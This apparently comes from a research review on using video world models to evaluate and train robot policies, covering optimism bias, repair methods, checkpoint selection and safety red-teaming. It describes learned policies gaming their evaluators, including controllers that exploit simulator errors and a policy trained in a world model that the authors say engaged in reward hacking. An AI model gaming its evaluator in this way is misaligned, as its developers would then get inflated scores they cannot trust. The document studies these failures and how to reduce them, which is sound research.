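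They then tested a released version of Cosmos Policy, a video model that also outputs robot actions and a value. It was optimistic, giving 79 per cent of the failures a value above 0.5. It was also insensitive to whether an action succeeded, with an average value of 0.601 for failing actions and 0.603 for successful ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.497, where guessing gives 0.5. A version for another simulator, RoboCasa, did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.634 on 225 attempts at opening and closing drawers and doors.

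The 79 per cent optimism rate may depend heavily on the model's familiarity with the demonstrations. Its training data already contained most of the 56 demonstrations, as successes, so it may have learned that certain scenes end in success. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations outside that data. The optimism rate was 26 per cent on those failures and about 86 per cent on the rest. But the 53 failures come from only three demonstrations, so the difference could also be due to the tasks.

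The 484 failures belong to LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. On LIBERO-10, another of the groups, the same model had a value optimism of only 2.5 per cent, but it was close to predicting failure for everything. It gave a value of 0.5 or less to 99.7 per cent of the successful attempts, and its AUROC was 0.48. The training target probably explains part of this. It shrinks by 1 per cent for every step left before success, so even a perfect model should output less than 0.5 when 69 or more steps remain, and LIBERO-10 has long tasks. The 0.5 threshold can't explain the AUROC, though, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold.

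### MiraBench

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested 12 set-ups of video models. For those that take motor commands, they altered the commands of a humanoid robot in six ways:

- halving the hand's grip from 40 per cent of the way through the attempt,
- almost fully opening the hand while it carries the object,
- running the hand's movements ahead of the arm's,
- shaking both arms during contact,
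- tilting the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees,
- stretching the arm's approach by 30 per cent so that it overshoots.

Models that take only text received a description of the same mistake.

The benchmark defines optimism bias as the probability that a video shows success when the true outcome is failure. Its automatic score measures something closer to insensitivity to changes in the robot's commands. A vision-language model compares late frames from an attempt with altered commands with the same frames from the attempt with unaltered commands. If the object is in roughly the same place in most of them, the attempt counts as biased, so two similar failures would count as optimism. Similar failures probably explain much of the score for the 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo before its extra training on the humanoid. It counted as biased in 87 per cent of cases, although its videos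 showed a completed task in only 18 per cent of attempts with unaltered commands.

People were also asked directly whether the altered attempt still showed success. They said yes for 60 per cent of 30 videos from the smaller DreamDojo, 38 per cent of 29 from Happy Horse, a commercial video model, and none of 29 from Wan 2.1. However, Yang and colleagues report the related bias rates inconsistently. For the smaller DreamDojo and Wan 2.1, an appendix gives 83.3 and 3.4 per cent, while a table in the main text gives 23.3 and 50 per cent. These results are good evidence that false successes occur, but not of how often they occur.

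The benchmark also assumes that every altered command fails, without running any of them. Xu and colleagues tested the same six kinds of alteration in LIBERO, and only 47 per cent of attempts failed even at full strength. Overshooting the approach caused 8 failures in 56 attempts. The assumption was more accurate on a real robot arm, where weak grips, early releases and slips always caused failure at the strengths they tried, though a tilted wrist often did not. Some of MiraBench's "false successes" may therefore be correct predictions.

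One case can't be explained that way. Yang and colleagues prompted the text-driven Wan 2.2 to show a robot trying to lift a milk carton but failing. In the generated video, the robot lifts the carton cleanly, and all 16 sampled frames passed the check for distorted objects. They attribute this to training data full of successful manipulation. That data can't be robot demonstrations, because Wan 2.2 wasn't trained on robot manipulation. The model may generally tend to show actions being completed, or it may have handled the words "but failed" badly. Either way, the model was given written instructions, so the case is weak evidence of how a model responds to motor commands.

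### Policies that fail by themselves

Altered demonstrations are artificial, and an evaluator has to handle the failures that policies actually produce. *DreamTrue* tests this with Ctrl-World as the rival model. Four policies made 240 attempts at two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, and 96 succeeded. Ctrl-World generated videos from the recorded actions, and people judged the videos without knowing which model had made them.

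| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Average error in success rate, with its sign | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

Ctrl-World overestimates the success rates of the weakest policies the most. The line that best fits its predictions is 8.7 points above the true rate for a policy that always fails and matches it for a policy that always succeeds. *Masked Visual Actions* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a world model that takes images of the moving robot as its action input, also consistently overestimates success rates.

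Ctrl-World turned 18 per cent of real failures into successes, and the figure for Cosmos Policy was 79 per cent. The two figures aren't comparable, because Ctrl-World's comes from people watching complete attempts and Cosmos Policy's from a number that a network outputs after a short burst of movement.

### Why predicted success rates can still be too low

Some evaluators underestimate success. The Gemini Robotics Team's Veo-based simulator predicted success rates that were too low in both ordinary and edited scenes. On block stacking, PiL-World and Ctrl-World predicted fewer successes than the real robot achieved. In *WorldFailBench*, DreamDojo showed nearly every attempt at one task failing.

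These results are compatible with optimistic bias, because a world model can make errors in both directions. Such errors make weak policies score too high and strong ones too low. In the RoboTwin test, Ctrl-World showed 18 per cent of the failures as successes and 14 per cent of the successes as failures. At those rates, a policy that really succeeds 20 per cent of the time would score about 12 points too high, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time about 7 points too low. (Ctrl-World's fitted line doesn't fall below the true rate for strong policies, so the two error rates must have varied between tasks or policies.) Part of Ctrl-World's average error of +5.4 points therefore comes from testing it on policies that failed 60 per cent of the time, and it might look unbiased on better ones.

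Long closed-loop rollouts also turn more real successes into failures, because the video can break down partway through. A simulator could therefore underestimate success rates overall and still turn many missed grasps into lifts. Detecting this requires comparing individual real attempts with their generated versions, which is difficult because a policy doesn't act identically twice. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator avoids that problem, but the policy then no longer responds to the generated video.

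The first version of WorldGym also scored a familiar policy too low and unfamiliar actions too high. This fits the idea that a model given unfamiliar actions falls back on the usual outcome, which in robot recordings is success.

### Where the bias comes from

The most common explanation is that robot recordings mostly show successes. People who steer robots to collect training data try to succeed, and curators often discard failed attempts. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence. After the smaller DreamDojo was trained further on humanoid recordings, the share of ordinary attempts it showed as completed rose from 14 to 92 per cent. The share of altered attempts that looked different from the unaltered ones fell from 49 to 23 per cent, though in the larger version it stayed at 13 per cent. Tseng and colleagues' experiments give stronger support, because adding policy attempts to the demonstrations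 sharply raised their evaluator's correlation on hard tasks.

But a shortage of failures can't be the whole cause. Xu and colleagues further trained a model on official LIBERO data, in which 300 of the 2,000 records were failed policy attempts. The resulting model had a value optimism of 79.5 per cent, and repeating the failures more often in training lowered it only to 78.3 per cent.

A second explanation is that the actions have too little influence on the prediction. Yang and colleagues write the probability of a video as the product of two factors:

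$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \cdot p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action})$$

If the scene alone makes a lift 19 times as likely as a miss, and the commanded action favours a miss by 5 to 1, a model that multiplies these odds would still generate a lift 79 per cent of the time. This formula is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the two factors inside a trained model. Its main prediction, that models respond weakly to actions, has direct support. Xu and colleagues took 40 recorded episodes from a two-armed robot and froze the actions, reversed them, or opened both grippers. The success predicted by a released Cosmos Policy model changed by less than 0.01. They didn't run the altered actions, so the test shows that the model's predicted success hardly depended on them, not that its predictions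 were wrong. The small response to scene changes in *WorldFailBench* may be a related fault, although there the objects changed and the policy chose its own actions.

The third explanation concerns what the recordings can teach. Suppose each situation x appears with only one action, $a = \pi(x)$. For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, Xu and colleagues define another that doesn't:

$$h(x) = f\bigl(x, \pi(x)\bigr)$$

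h and f give the same prediction on every recorded example, so training can't favour the one that uses the action.

This changes if the data contain the same situation twice, with one action that succeeds and one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per example under the usual training loss, while a predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. The proof shows that a model trained on ordinary recordings can ignore actions, but not that trained models do so for this reason, because real recordings contain many similar situations with different actions, and a network can learn from those.

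### Repairing a released model

Xu and colleagues tried to supply the missing pairs with a method called CureWM:

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing.
2. Alter the actions from some point on, at several strengths, and leave everything before that point unchanged.
3. Run each altered sequence in the simulator or on the robot and record whether it succeeds.
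4. Train the released model further on the failures, the altered attempts that still succeeded, and the original data, without changing its design or its training loss.

For LIBERO, CureWM was trained on the official data plus 242 failures and 580 successes from altered LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, and tested on replays of other demonstrations. The table compares it with a model trained for the same number of steps on the official data alone. False alarms are successful attempts with a value of 0.5 or less.

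| Task group | Optimism, official data | Optimism, CureWM | False alarms, official data | False alarms, CureWM | AUROC, official data | AUROC, CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% | 30% | 31% | 38% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% | 48% | 36% | 35% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% | 37% | 57% | 59% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% | 3% | 99% | 99% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

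The drop to 30 per cent on LIBERO-Goal comes from the best of four training runs. Across all four, optimism ranged from 30 to 43 per cent and averaged 38. In the best run, false alarms rose from 31 to 38 per cent. The method also helped on two groups for which it had no altered demonstrations, but it had no effect on LIBERO-10.

Much of the improvement came on attempts with weak grips, early releases or tilted wrists. For tilted wrists, the false alarm rate rose from 35 to 68 per cent, so the model seems partly to have learned that a tilted wrist means failure. But it also got better at telling successes from failures among attempts with the same alteration at the same strength, which a simple rule about types of alteration couldn't do. The average AUROC for these comparisons rose from 0.54 to 0.71.

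The model's videos improved less than its value estimates. On 231 of the failures, value optimism fell from 73 to 28 per cent, while the share of generated images that looked more like the successful outcome than the failed one fell only from 56 to 45 per cent. This matters for policy testing because in most evaluators the judge works from the video.

### Fresh failures or altered demonstrations?

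A simpler fix would be to run a policy, collect its failures and train on those. Xu and colleagues ran Cosmos Policy 8,000 times on LIBERO-Goal and got 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. They then compared training on 140 of these with training on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. They matched the two sets by task and trained on each for the same number of steps, alongside the same successful attempts.

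| Failures in the training data | Value optimism | Mean value of failures | Mean value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Fresh policy failures added | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Altered demonstrations added | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures lowered the value of successes almost as much as that of failures, so the model became more pessimistic but not much better at telling the two apart. Altered demonstrations mainly lowered the value of failures.

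However, the comparison favours the altered demonstrations because the test set consists of the same kinds of alteration. Fresh failures might work better for detecting a new policy's failures, which is what an evaluator has to do in practice. The RoboCasa results suggest that altered demonstrations help with this too, since AUROC on the 225 drawer and door attempts rose from 0.63 to 0.84 after training on altered grasping, drawer and door attempts.

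Running the altered actions to check their outcomes also mattered. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt a failure, including the 580 that succeeded, optimism on the test set was 58 per cent, compared with 30 per cent with the correct labels, and the gap was 0.103, compared with 0.282.

### A real robot arm

Ctrl-World outputs video but no value, so Xu and colleagues compared its predicted final images with recordings of what really happened. For an action sequence a, they calculate

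$$s(a) = d\bigl(\hat z(a), z^-\bigr) - d\bigl(\hat z(a), z^+\bigr)$$

where $\hat z(a)$ is the predicted image in compressed form, $z^-$ and $z^+$ are the recorded failure and success, and d is the average squared difference. A positive score for a failing action means that the prediction looks more like the success.

The task was to pick up a cup and place it. Two versions of Ctrl-World were trained on this robot's successful demonstrations, and one was also trained on 90 failed and 24 successful altered attempts. Over two rounds of tests with 30 failing sequences, the version trained only on the demonstrations had a positive score for 27, and the version with the additional training had a positive score for 10.

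The image score probably overstates the problem. In the first round, three people who didn't know which model had made which video judged the 15 failing sequences. They saw success in 8 of the videos from Ctrl-World before the repair and in none from the repaired model, compared with 13 and 6 by the image score. The repair helped by both measures, but repairing the model on the cup task didn't help it with picking up a cube, so a developer may need to run new altered attempts on the real robot for every task.

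### Training without running the actions

*DreamTrue* avoids the extra robot time by generating video of new movements without running them on a robot. It moves the end point of a recorded movement, calculates the joint positions that would reach it, and has the world model generate what follows. A vision-language model trained on people's annotations scores each video for defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction, such as a cup rising after a missed grasp. Reinforcement learning then favours videos with fewer predicted defects.

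On 160 altered movements, three annotators found interaction defects in 48 per cent of the videos before this training and in 6 per cent after it. However, GE-Sim 2.0 already had defects in only 7.5 per cent of its videos on the same test.

A physically plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. If the real gripper would miss the cup by a few millimetres, a video in which it grips and lifts the cup has no visible defect. The scoring model receives only the generated video, so it can't detect this error, and the training could even reward a clean false success over a slightly blurred but correct failure. The method should work best on errors that make the video visibly inconsistent.

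Neither repair has yet been shown to make a world model better at ranking policies. Xu and colleagues didn't test ranking. The RoboTwin test in *DreamTrue* compares the finished model with Ctrl-World, which differs from it in size, training data and the way it receives actions, and includes no version without the reinforcement learning. Running the same policies in one model before and after its repair would settle the question. (Developers can also leave the model alone and use a few real trials to correct its scores.)

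## Can a policy score well by exploiting the simulator's errors?

A policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors, and how easily depends on how its developers use the scores. *Exploitation* means getting a high score from the evaluator's errors rather than from real competence. When developers only score a finished policy, it has had no chance to adapt to the errors and benefits from them only by accident. When they score many policies and keep the best, they tend to keep one that the errors happened to favour. When they train a policy inside the world model, each update moves the policy towards whatever the model rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake.

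### The agent that put out fireballs

In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) recorded 10,000 attempts by a random player at a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. They trained a small world model on the recordings to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

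In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. This doesn't work in the real game. The controller received the model's internal state as well as the picture, which they thought made the trick easier to find. Robot policies normally receive only generated images and joint readings, so they can't use the model's internal state to find such tricks.

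Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. The model assigns probabilities to several possible next frames and picks one at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
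| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random player | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100, so there was nothing to learn from training. That score is evidence of a broken simulator more than of a clever trick by the controller. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game.

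Randomness makes a trick unreliable only if the model gives the right outcome a reasonable probability. If a video model shows a missed grasp as a lift 95% of the time, a policy that misses still collects nearly all the reward. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to find out that a temperature of 1.15 worked best. For a robot, that would require real trials.

An evolutionary algorithm trained the controller by scoring many versions of it, keeping the best and generating new versions similar to them. This repeated selection was enough to find the exploit. A robot team does something similar, with far fewer rounds, when it scores its checkpoints in a world model, keeps the best one and continues training from it.

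### Making the model pessimistic

Later researchers changed the reward instead. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies from a fixed set of recordings, where no new data would ever correct the model's mistakes. They subtracted a penalty wherever the model was likely to be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error when the robot takes action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that error. Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's total reward in the penalised model is a lower bound on its real total reward. A policy can then raise its score by exploiting the model's errors only if the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

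The guarantee requires a large penalty. For rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99 in the proof, so an error of 0.01 takes away nearly the maximum reward for one step. For a task scored once at the end, the guarantee weakens with every step, much as the simulation lemma's does.

Nobody knows the true error either, so Yu and colleagues estimated it from the variance that their learned models predicted. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that in practice the supposed upper bound relies on heuristics like this one, computed from an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same task.

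Kidambi and colleagues introduced MOReL in the same year. It ends a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, which discourages the policy from leaving familiar states. MOPO, by contrast, lets a policy take a few risky steps and come back.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

A score can be inflated without any training in the model. Suppose a developer has n checkpoints that all truly succeed half the time, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score is then, on average,

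$$0.5 + 0.10\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The best of 10 checkpoints therefore looks like 0.65 and the best of 100 like 0.75, and the developer who installs either gets a robot that works half the time.

Real checkpoints do differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.5, choosing by score does find better ones, but the score overstates how much better they are:

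| Checkpoints | Highest score, all truly 50% | Highest score, true rates vary | True rate of the chosen checkpoint | True rate of the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% | 53% | 58% |
| 100 | 75% | 78% | 56% | 63% |

With 100 checkpoints, the developer gains 6 points of real success and expects 28.

The remedy depends on where the errors come from. With only 25 rollouts per checkpoint, the success rate has a standard error of 10 points, so the highest-scoring checkpoint's score is probably inflated by luck. Scoring that checkpoint again on only new rollouts removes this part of the inflation. It doesn't help if the world model consistently shows a successful lift when the checkpoint misses a cup in its usual way, because the new rollouts will contain the same false lifts.

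Checkpoints from one training run probably share many of their errors, which makes the problem smaller. A shared error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it can't favour one checkpoint. If the correlation between checkpoints' errors were 0.75, the best of 10 would appear to score 0.58 instead of 0.65.

### Training robot policies inside video models

Training applies more pressure than selection because the policy keeps changing in response to its scores. Several recent systems train VLAs with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The program generates a group of rollouts from the same starting image and gives each one an *advantage*,

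$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout i, and $\bar R$ and sd(R) are the average and standard deviation over the group. The update makes actions from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group would fail on a real robot, but the world model shows one of them as a success. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.47 and the other seven get −0.35 each. The policy learns most from the one rollout that the model got wrong.

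In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA inside a world model and regularly tested it in LIBERO, the physics simulator that the world model imitated. The success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. A constant optimistic bias would keep the gap between the two rates about the same, so a growing gap suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the world model's errors.

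A policy can also collect false rewards through the judge's errors. In WoVR, the judge is a small network that checks the generated frames, and a rollout counts as a success from the first frame that passes. If the network wrongly passed one frame in 1,000, independently, a failed attempt of 512 frames would have a 40 per cent chance of counting as a success. The real chance is probably lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but a policy that lingers near success still gives the network many opportunities to pass a frame wrongly.

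In World-VLA-Loop, Liu and colleagues trained a policy in a world model to push a cube into a dustpan. After one round of training, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the world model didn't simulate such movements accurately. They call this reward hacking. They then ran this policy, added its successes and near-misses to the world model's training data, retrained the world model, and trained the original policy again. The resulting policy pushed more precisely. Both rounds started from the same policy, so the improvement can't come from longer training.

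It could still come from having more data of any kind, which Jiang and colleagues tested directly. They trained policies in three versions of the world model and averaged their success rates over two groups of LIBERO tasks. The original policy succeeded in 50.0 per cent of attempts.

| Recordings used to train the world model | Success rate after training the policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
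| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the partly trained one | 82.5% |

Adding a thousand more recordings of the old policy gained 1.7 points, while adding a thousand of the new policy gained 6.7. Jiang and colleagues also started some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the policy usually fails, so that the model had less time to drift before the decisive contact. Without these later starting frames, the last figure fell to 79.7 per cent.

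### Paying less for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, left the world model alone and lowered the reward for suspicious video. Their detector network receives eight generated frames, the commanded actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It outputs a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The reward becomes

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. To train the detector, they replayed recorded actions in the world model and compared the generated frames with the recorded ones for appearance, depth and motion, along with image quality.

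On 50 short human-labelled clips, the detector's AUROC was 0.94, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.86 to 0.99. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others.

The penalty is weaker than it seems, however, and training can still substantially reinforce a false success. If only one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward, and that rollout is a hallucination with H = 0.8, then a penalty with α = 0.3 lowers its reward from 1 to 0.76. Its advantage stays at 2.47, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the reduction. If another rollout in the group succeeds cleanly, the advantages are 1.31 for the hallucination and 1.89 for the clean success, compared with 1.62 for both without the penalty.

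After 200 training steps with α = 0.3, the detector raised success by 8.0 points on one group of LIBERO tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third. With a stronger penalty (α = 1), success on the third group rose by 2.2 points instead. Chen and colleagues also compared HaWMPO with WoVR, which they reproduced without its retraining step. On the second group, their reproduction reached 49.6 per cent, while Jiang and colleagues' own version without retraining reached 76.2. This 26.6-point gap is about ten times the detector's gain on those tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

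### Before and after on real robots

Despite the false rewards, training policies in video models has improved their performance on physical robots. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended WoVR to several cameras and longer tasks, including one of about 70 seconds in which two arms pack a phone into a box.

| Method | Robot and task | Before | After | Real trials per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
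| WoVR | Franka arm, 3 tasks | 51.1% | 80.0% | 90 |
| WoVR | Piper arm, 3 tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% | 90 |
| WoVR+ | ARX-5 arms, 6 tasks | 39.2% | 55.8% | 120 |
| WoVR+ | Phone packing | 30% | 75% | 20 |
| HaWMPO | G1 humanoid, 2 tasks | 67.5% | 80.0% | 40 |
| World-VLA-Loop | Placing a cup | 13.3% | 36.7%, then 50.0% after retraining | 30 before and after round one |
| World-VLA-Loop | Pushing a cube | 26.7% | 40.0%, then 53.3% after retraining | 30 before and after round one |

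Some of these gains are less certain than others. HaWMPO's gain, from 27 to 32 successes in 40 trials, could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues call it preliminary. The phone-packing figure is the highest of five training variants with 20 trials each, so the selection effect described above probably inflates it somewhat, although that variant is the method Zhou and colleagues were proposing. Another variant scored 20 per cent, below the untrained policy's 30, which they attribute to too little practice of the last stage, closing the lid, rather than to exploitation.

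All of these numbers compare a policy's real success rate before and after training, so they don't measure how far the world model overestimated that rate. If a policy's score in the model rose from 15 to 90 per cent while its real success rate rose from 15 to 40, the training would have been worthwhile, but the score would still be badly wrong. A team can therefore reasonably train a policy in a world model even if the model's success rates are too inaccurate to report.

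### How much of this applies to evaluation alone?

The direct demonstrations above all involve training or evolutionary search inside the model. The evidence about policies that developers only score there is less direct. Zhou and colleagues compared real and generated success rates for six pairs of task and policy, with 120 attempts each on the robot and in the model, before training any policy in the model. The correlation was 0.97, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 1.00 by Fisher's formula. This is reassuring for policies that haven't trained in the model, but it doesn't show that scores will remain accurate for policies that later do. WoVR's growing gap is a reason to expect worse agreement for those policies.

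The early version of WorldGym gave inflated scores to unfamiliar actions, and WorldEval uses internal signals from the policies it tests. Of the cases where no one optimised a policy against the evaluator, these two come closest to exploitation.

Selection from a large pool matters most to developers, and they could measure its effect with a modest experiment. They would score 100 checkpoints in the world model, then run the top one and ten chosen at random on the robot. If the world model overestimates the top checkpoint by much more than the random ones, selection has inflated its score. A comparison of eight published policies can hardly detect this because it has only one top-scoring policy.

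### Do the defences work for an evaluator?

An uncertainty penalty is a reasonable precaution in training, where a policy loses little by staying close to the model's training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. In evaluation, the penalty can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose policy A succeeds 60 per cent of the time with an unusual approach to the cup, and policy B succeeds 50 per cent of the time with a familiar one. If the penalty is 15 points for A and 2 for B, B scores 48 and A scores 45, although A succeeds more often. Testers would do better to leave the penalty out of the score and use the uncertainty to decide which policies need real trials.

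Many of these methods use an ensemble of models to estimate uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disagreement between the models measures uncertainty caused by limited data. It can't detect errors that all the models share. Five video models trained on the same mostly successful recordings may all show a missed grasp as a successful lift, and their agreement would then wrongly suggest that the prediction is reliable. Using five models with billions of parameters each also takes five times the computing of one.

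Testing a policy in a second evaluator, one it never trained in, removes the errors that only the first evaluator makes. How much this helps depends on how similar the two evaluators' errors are. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6, a checkpoint that looked 25 points too good in the first evaluator will look about 15 points too good in the second. WoVR, WoVR+ and HaWMPO all build on the same version of Wan 2.2, so a second model from that family might share many of their errors. The second evaluator also has to stay out of routine use, because if a team picks checkpoints with it every week, the checkpoints will start to fit its errors too.

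Periodic real trials are the defence with the best evidence, since retraining on the updated policy's own runs helped in both WoVR and World-VLA-Loop, but they also take the most work. WoVR's 1,000 extra recordings came from a simulator, and collecting that many on a robot, at two and a half minutes each, would take about 42 hours. Checking a single chosen policy takes far less time. If the evaluator predicts a 75 per cent success rate and the true rate is 50 per cent, the policy has only a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in 15 or more of 20 real trials.

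Those 20 trials have to be new, run after the choice, because real trials are noisy too. If a team runs ten checkpoints 20 times each on the robot, and each has a true success rate of 50 per cent, then on average the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 67 per cent.

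## Can a generated video foresee collisions, breakage and spills?

Twenty real trials are a reasonable way to check a policy's success rate, but nobody would run them to find out how often a robot arm hits a person's hand. A world model can generate those trials without putting anyone at risk, and an image editor can add a knife, a full glass or a person to the scene. Testing dangerous situations is therefore among the most attractive uses of generated video, though probably also the hardest.

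People who record robot demonstrations avoid accidents, so world models have few to learn from. Google also filters Veo's training videos to remove unsafe content, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. This may bias a model toward success, so that it shows the arm finishing a task without accident when the real arm would knock something over.

Much of what makes a contact harmful is also invisible. A gripper that squeezes a wine glass with 50 newtons looks much like one that squeezes it with 5 until the glass breaks, and a hot pan looks like a cold one. A real arm's joint readings would give a clue to the force, but PiL-World and RoboWorld calculate those readings from the commands.

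Even a perfect world model would need many rollouts to reveal rare accidents. If a policy knocks something over once in 200 attempts on average, a test of 80 rollouts will show no accident about two times out of three.

### Tasks completed with damage done

A success score doesn't count damage that the robot does on the way. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *unsafe success* for an attempt that reaches its goal but violates a safety condition. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on top of the can. The robot picks up the can and the bottle falls, but the attempt counts as a success because the can ends up on the plate.

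Their benchmark has 97 such tasks in a physics simulator. In 27 of them the hazard is already in the starting scene, like the bottle. In 40 it arises on the way, as when the robot has to carry a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. In the other 30 it appears at the end, as when the robot lets go of an orange too high above a plate and the orange rolls off. The simulator tracks every object's position and contacts, so a program can check each attempt. A contact counts if it exceeds 0.1 newtons and lasts several frames. After the robot completes the task, the simulation runs for another five seconds to catch objects that slide or fall.

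Luo and colleagues ran four policies 30 times on each task. The policies completed 33.7 per cent of the attempts but only 9.8 per cent safely, so 71 per cent of the successes were unsafe. The unsafe share can't be assumed to hold for ordinary tasks, because every task in the study has a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal. π0.5 completed 41 per cent of its attempts and DreamZero 31 per cent, but each completed only about 11 per cent safely. An evaluator that predicted success rates perfectly would put π0.5 ten points ahead and would not show that the two completed tasks safely about equally often.

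Describing the hazard in the instruction and telling the robot to move the bottle first didn't help. The policies completed only 22 per cent of their attempts, and 73 per cent of the completed attempts were still unsafe.

Luo and colleagues showed people rendered videos of 240 attempts, each with its safety requirement written out. The published percentages imply that the viewers flagged 162 attempts, the automatic checks flagged 167, and the two disagreed on only nine. Viewers who know what to look for can therefore catch most of these accidents on video, although Luo and colleagues warn that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see. But these videos came from a physics simulator that computed the bottle's fall, and a world model might not generate the fall at all.

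### Red teaming with edited scenes

*Red teaming* is a deliberate search for a system's dangerous behaviour. The Gemini Robotics Team used its Veo-based simulator for this in four steps:

1. They generated pairs of a tabletop scene and a request to the robot, using image editing to add hazards.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a critic, threw out the unsuitable pairs.
3. The policy that did best in ordinary scenes acted out the remaining requests in the world model.
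4. The team looked for dangerous behaviour in the videos and rebuilt some of the scenes with props for the real robot.

The critic kept a pair only if the scene held a hazard that could not be recognised from the picture or the request alone. The task also had to leave room for the robot to make a mistake. For example, the request might say "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe, a knife might need gripping by its handle, or a person might be within reach. The team left out requests whose wording alone shows they are dangerous, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those without any rollout.

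In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a human hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the team rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

These are good examples of what generated video can do now, partly because they require little simulated physics. The video only has to show where the arm goes, and the viewer can infer what scissors do to a screen. World models are generally better at predicting the arm's movement than what happens to objects, so a spill or a toppled stack would be a much harder test.

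The team doesn't report how many scenes it tried, how many videos showed danger, or how many of those dangers the real robot failed to repeat. It also doesn't report how often the real robot behaved dangerously when the video looked safe. If the policy would behave dangerously in 20 of 100 scenes, a world model that predicted 18 of them and one that predicted 2 could both have produced these two examples. A video could also show a danger that wouldn't occur in reality. In another of the team's videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

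This can still be a useful way to search for hazards, because one test with props is enough to dismiss a false alarm, and a confirmed hazard is real however the team found it. The team recommends combining large-scale testing in video with careful small-scale testing on hardware. The method can't yet support a claim that a policy is safe because nothing went wrong in the videos.

In WorldEval, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that their system can act as a safety detector and prevent dangerous actions by newly developed robot models. The high correlation between its results and real success rates is weak support for this, because they say they aim to rank policies correctly, not to replicate each one's behaviour. To catch a dangerous action, the system must reproduce the behaviour accurately.

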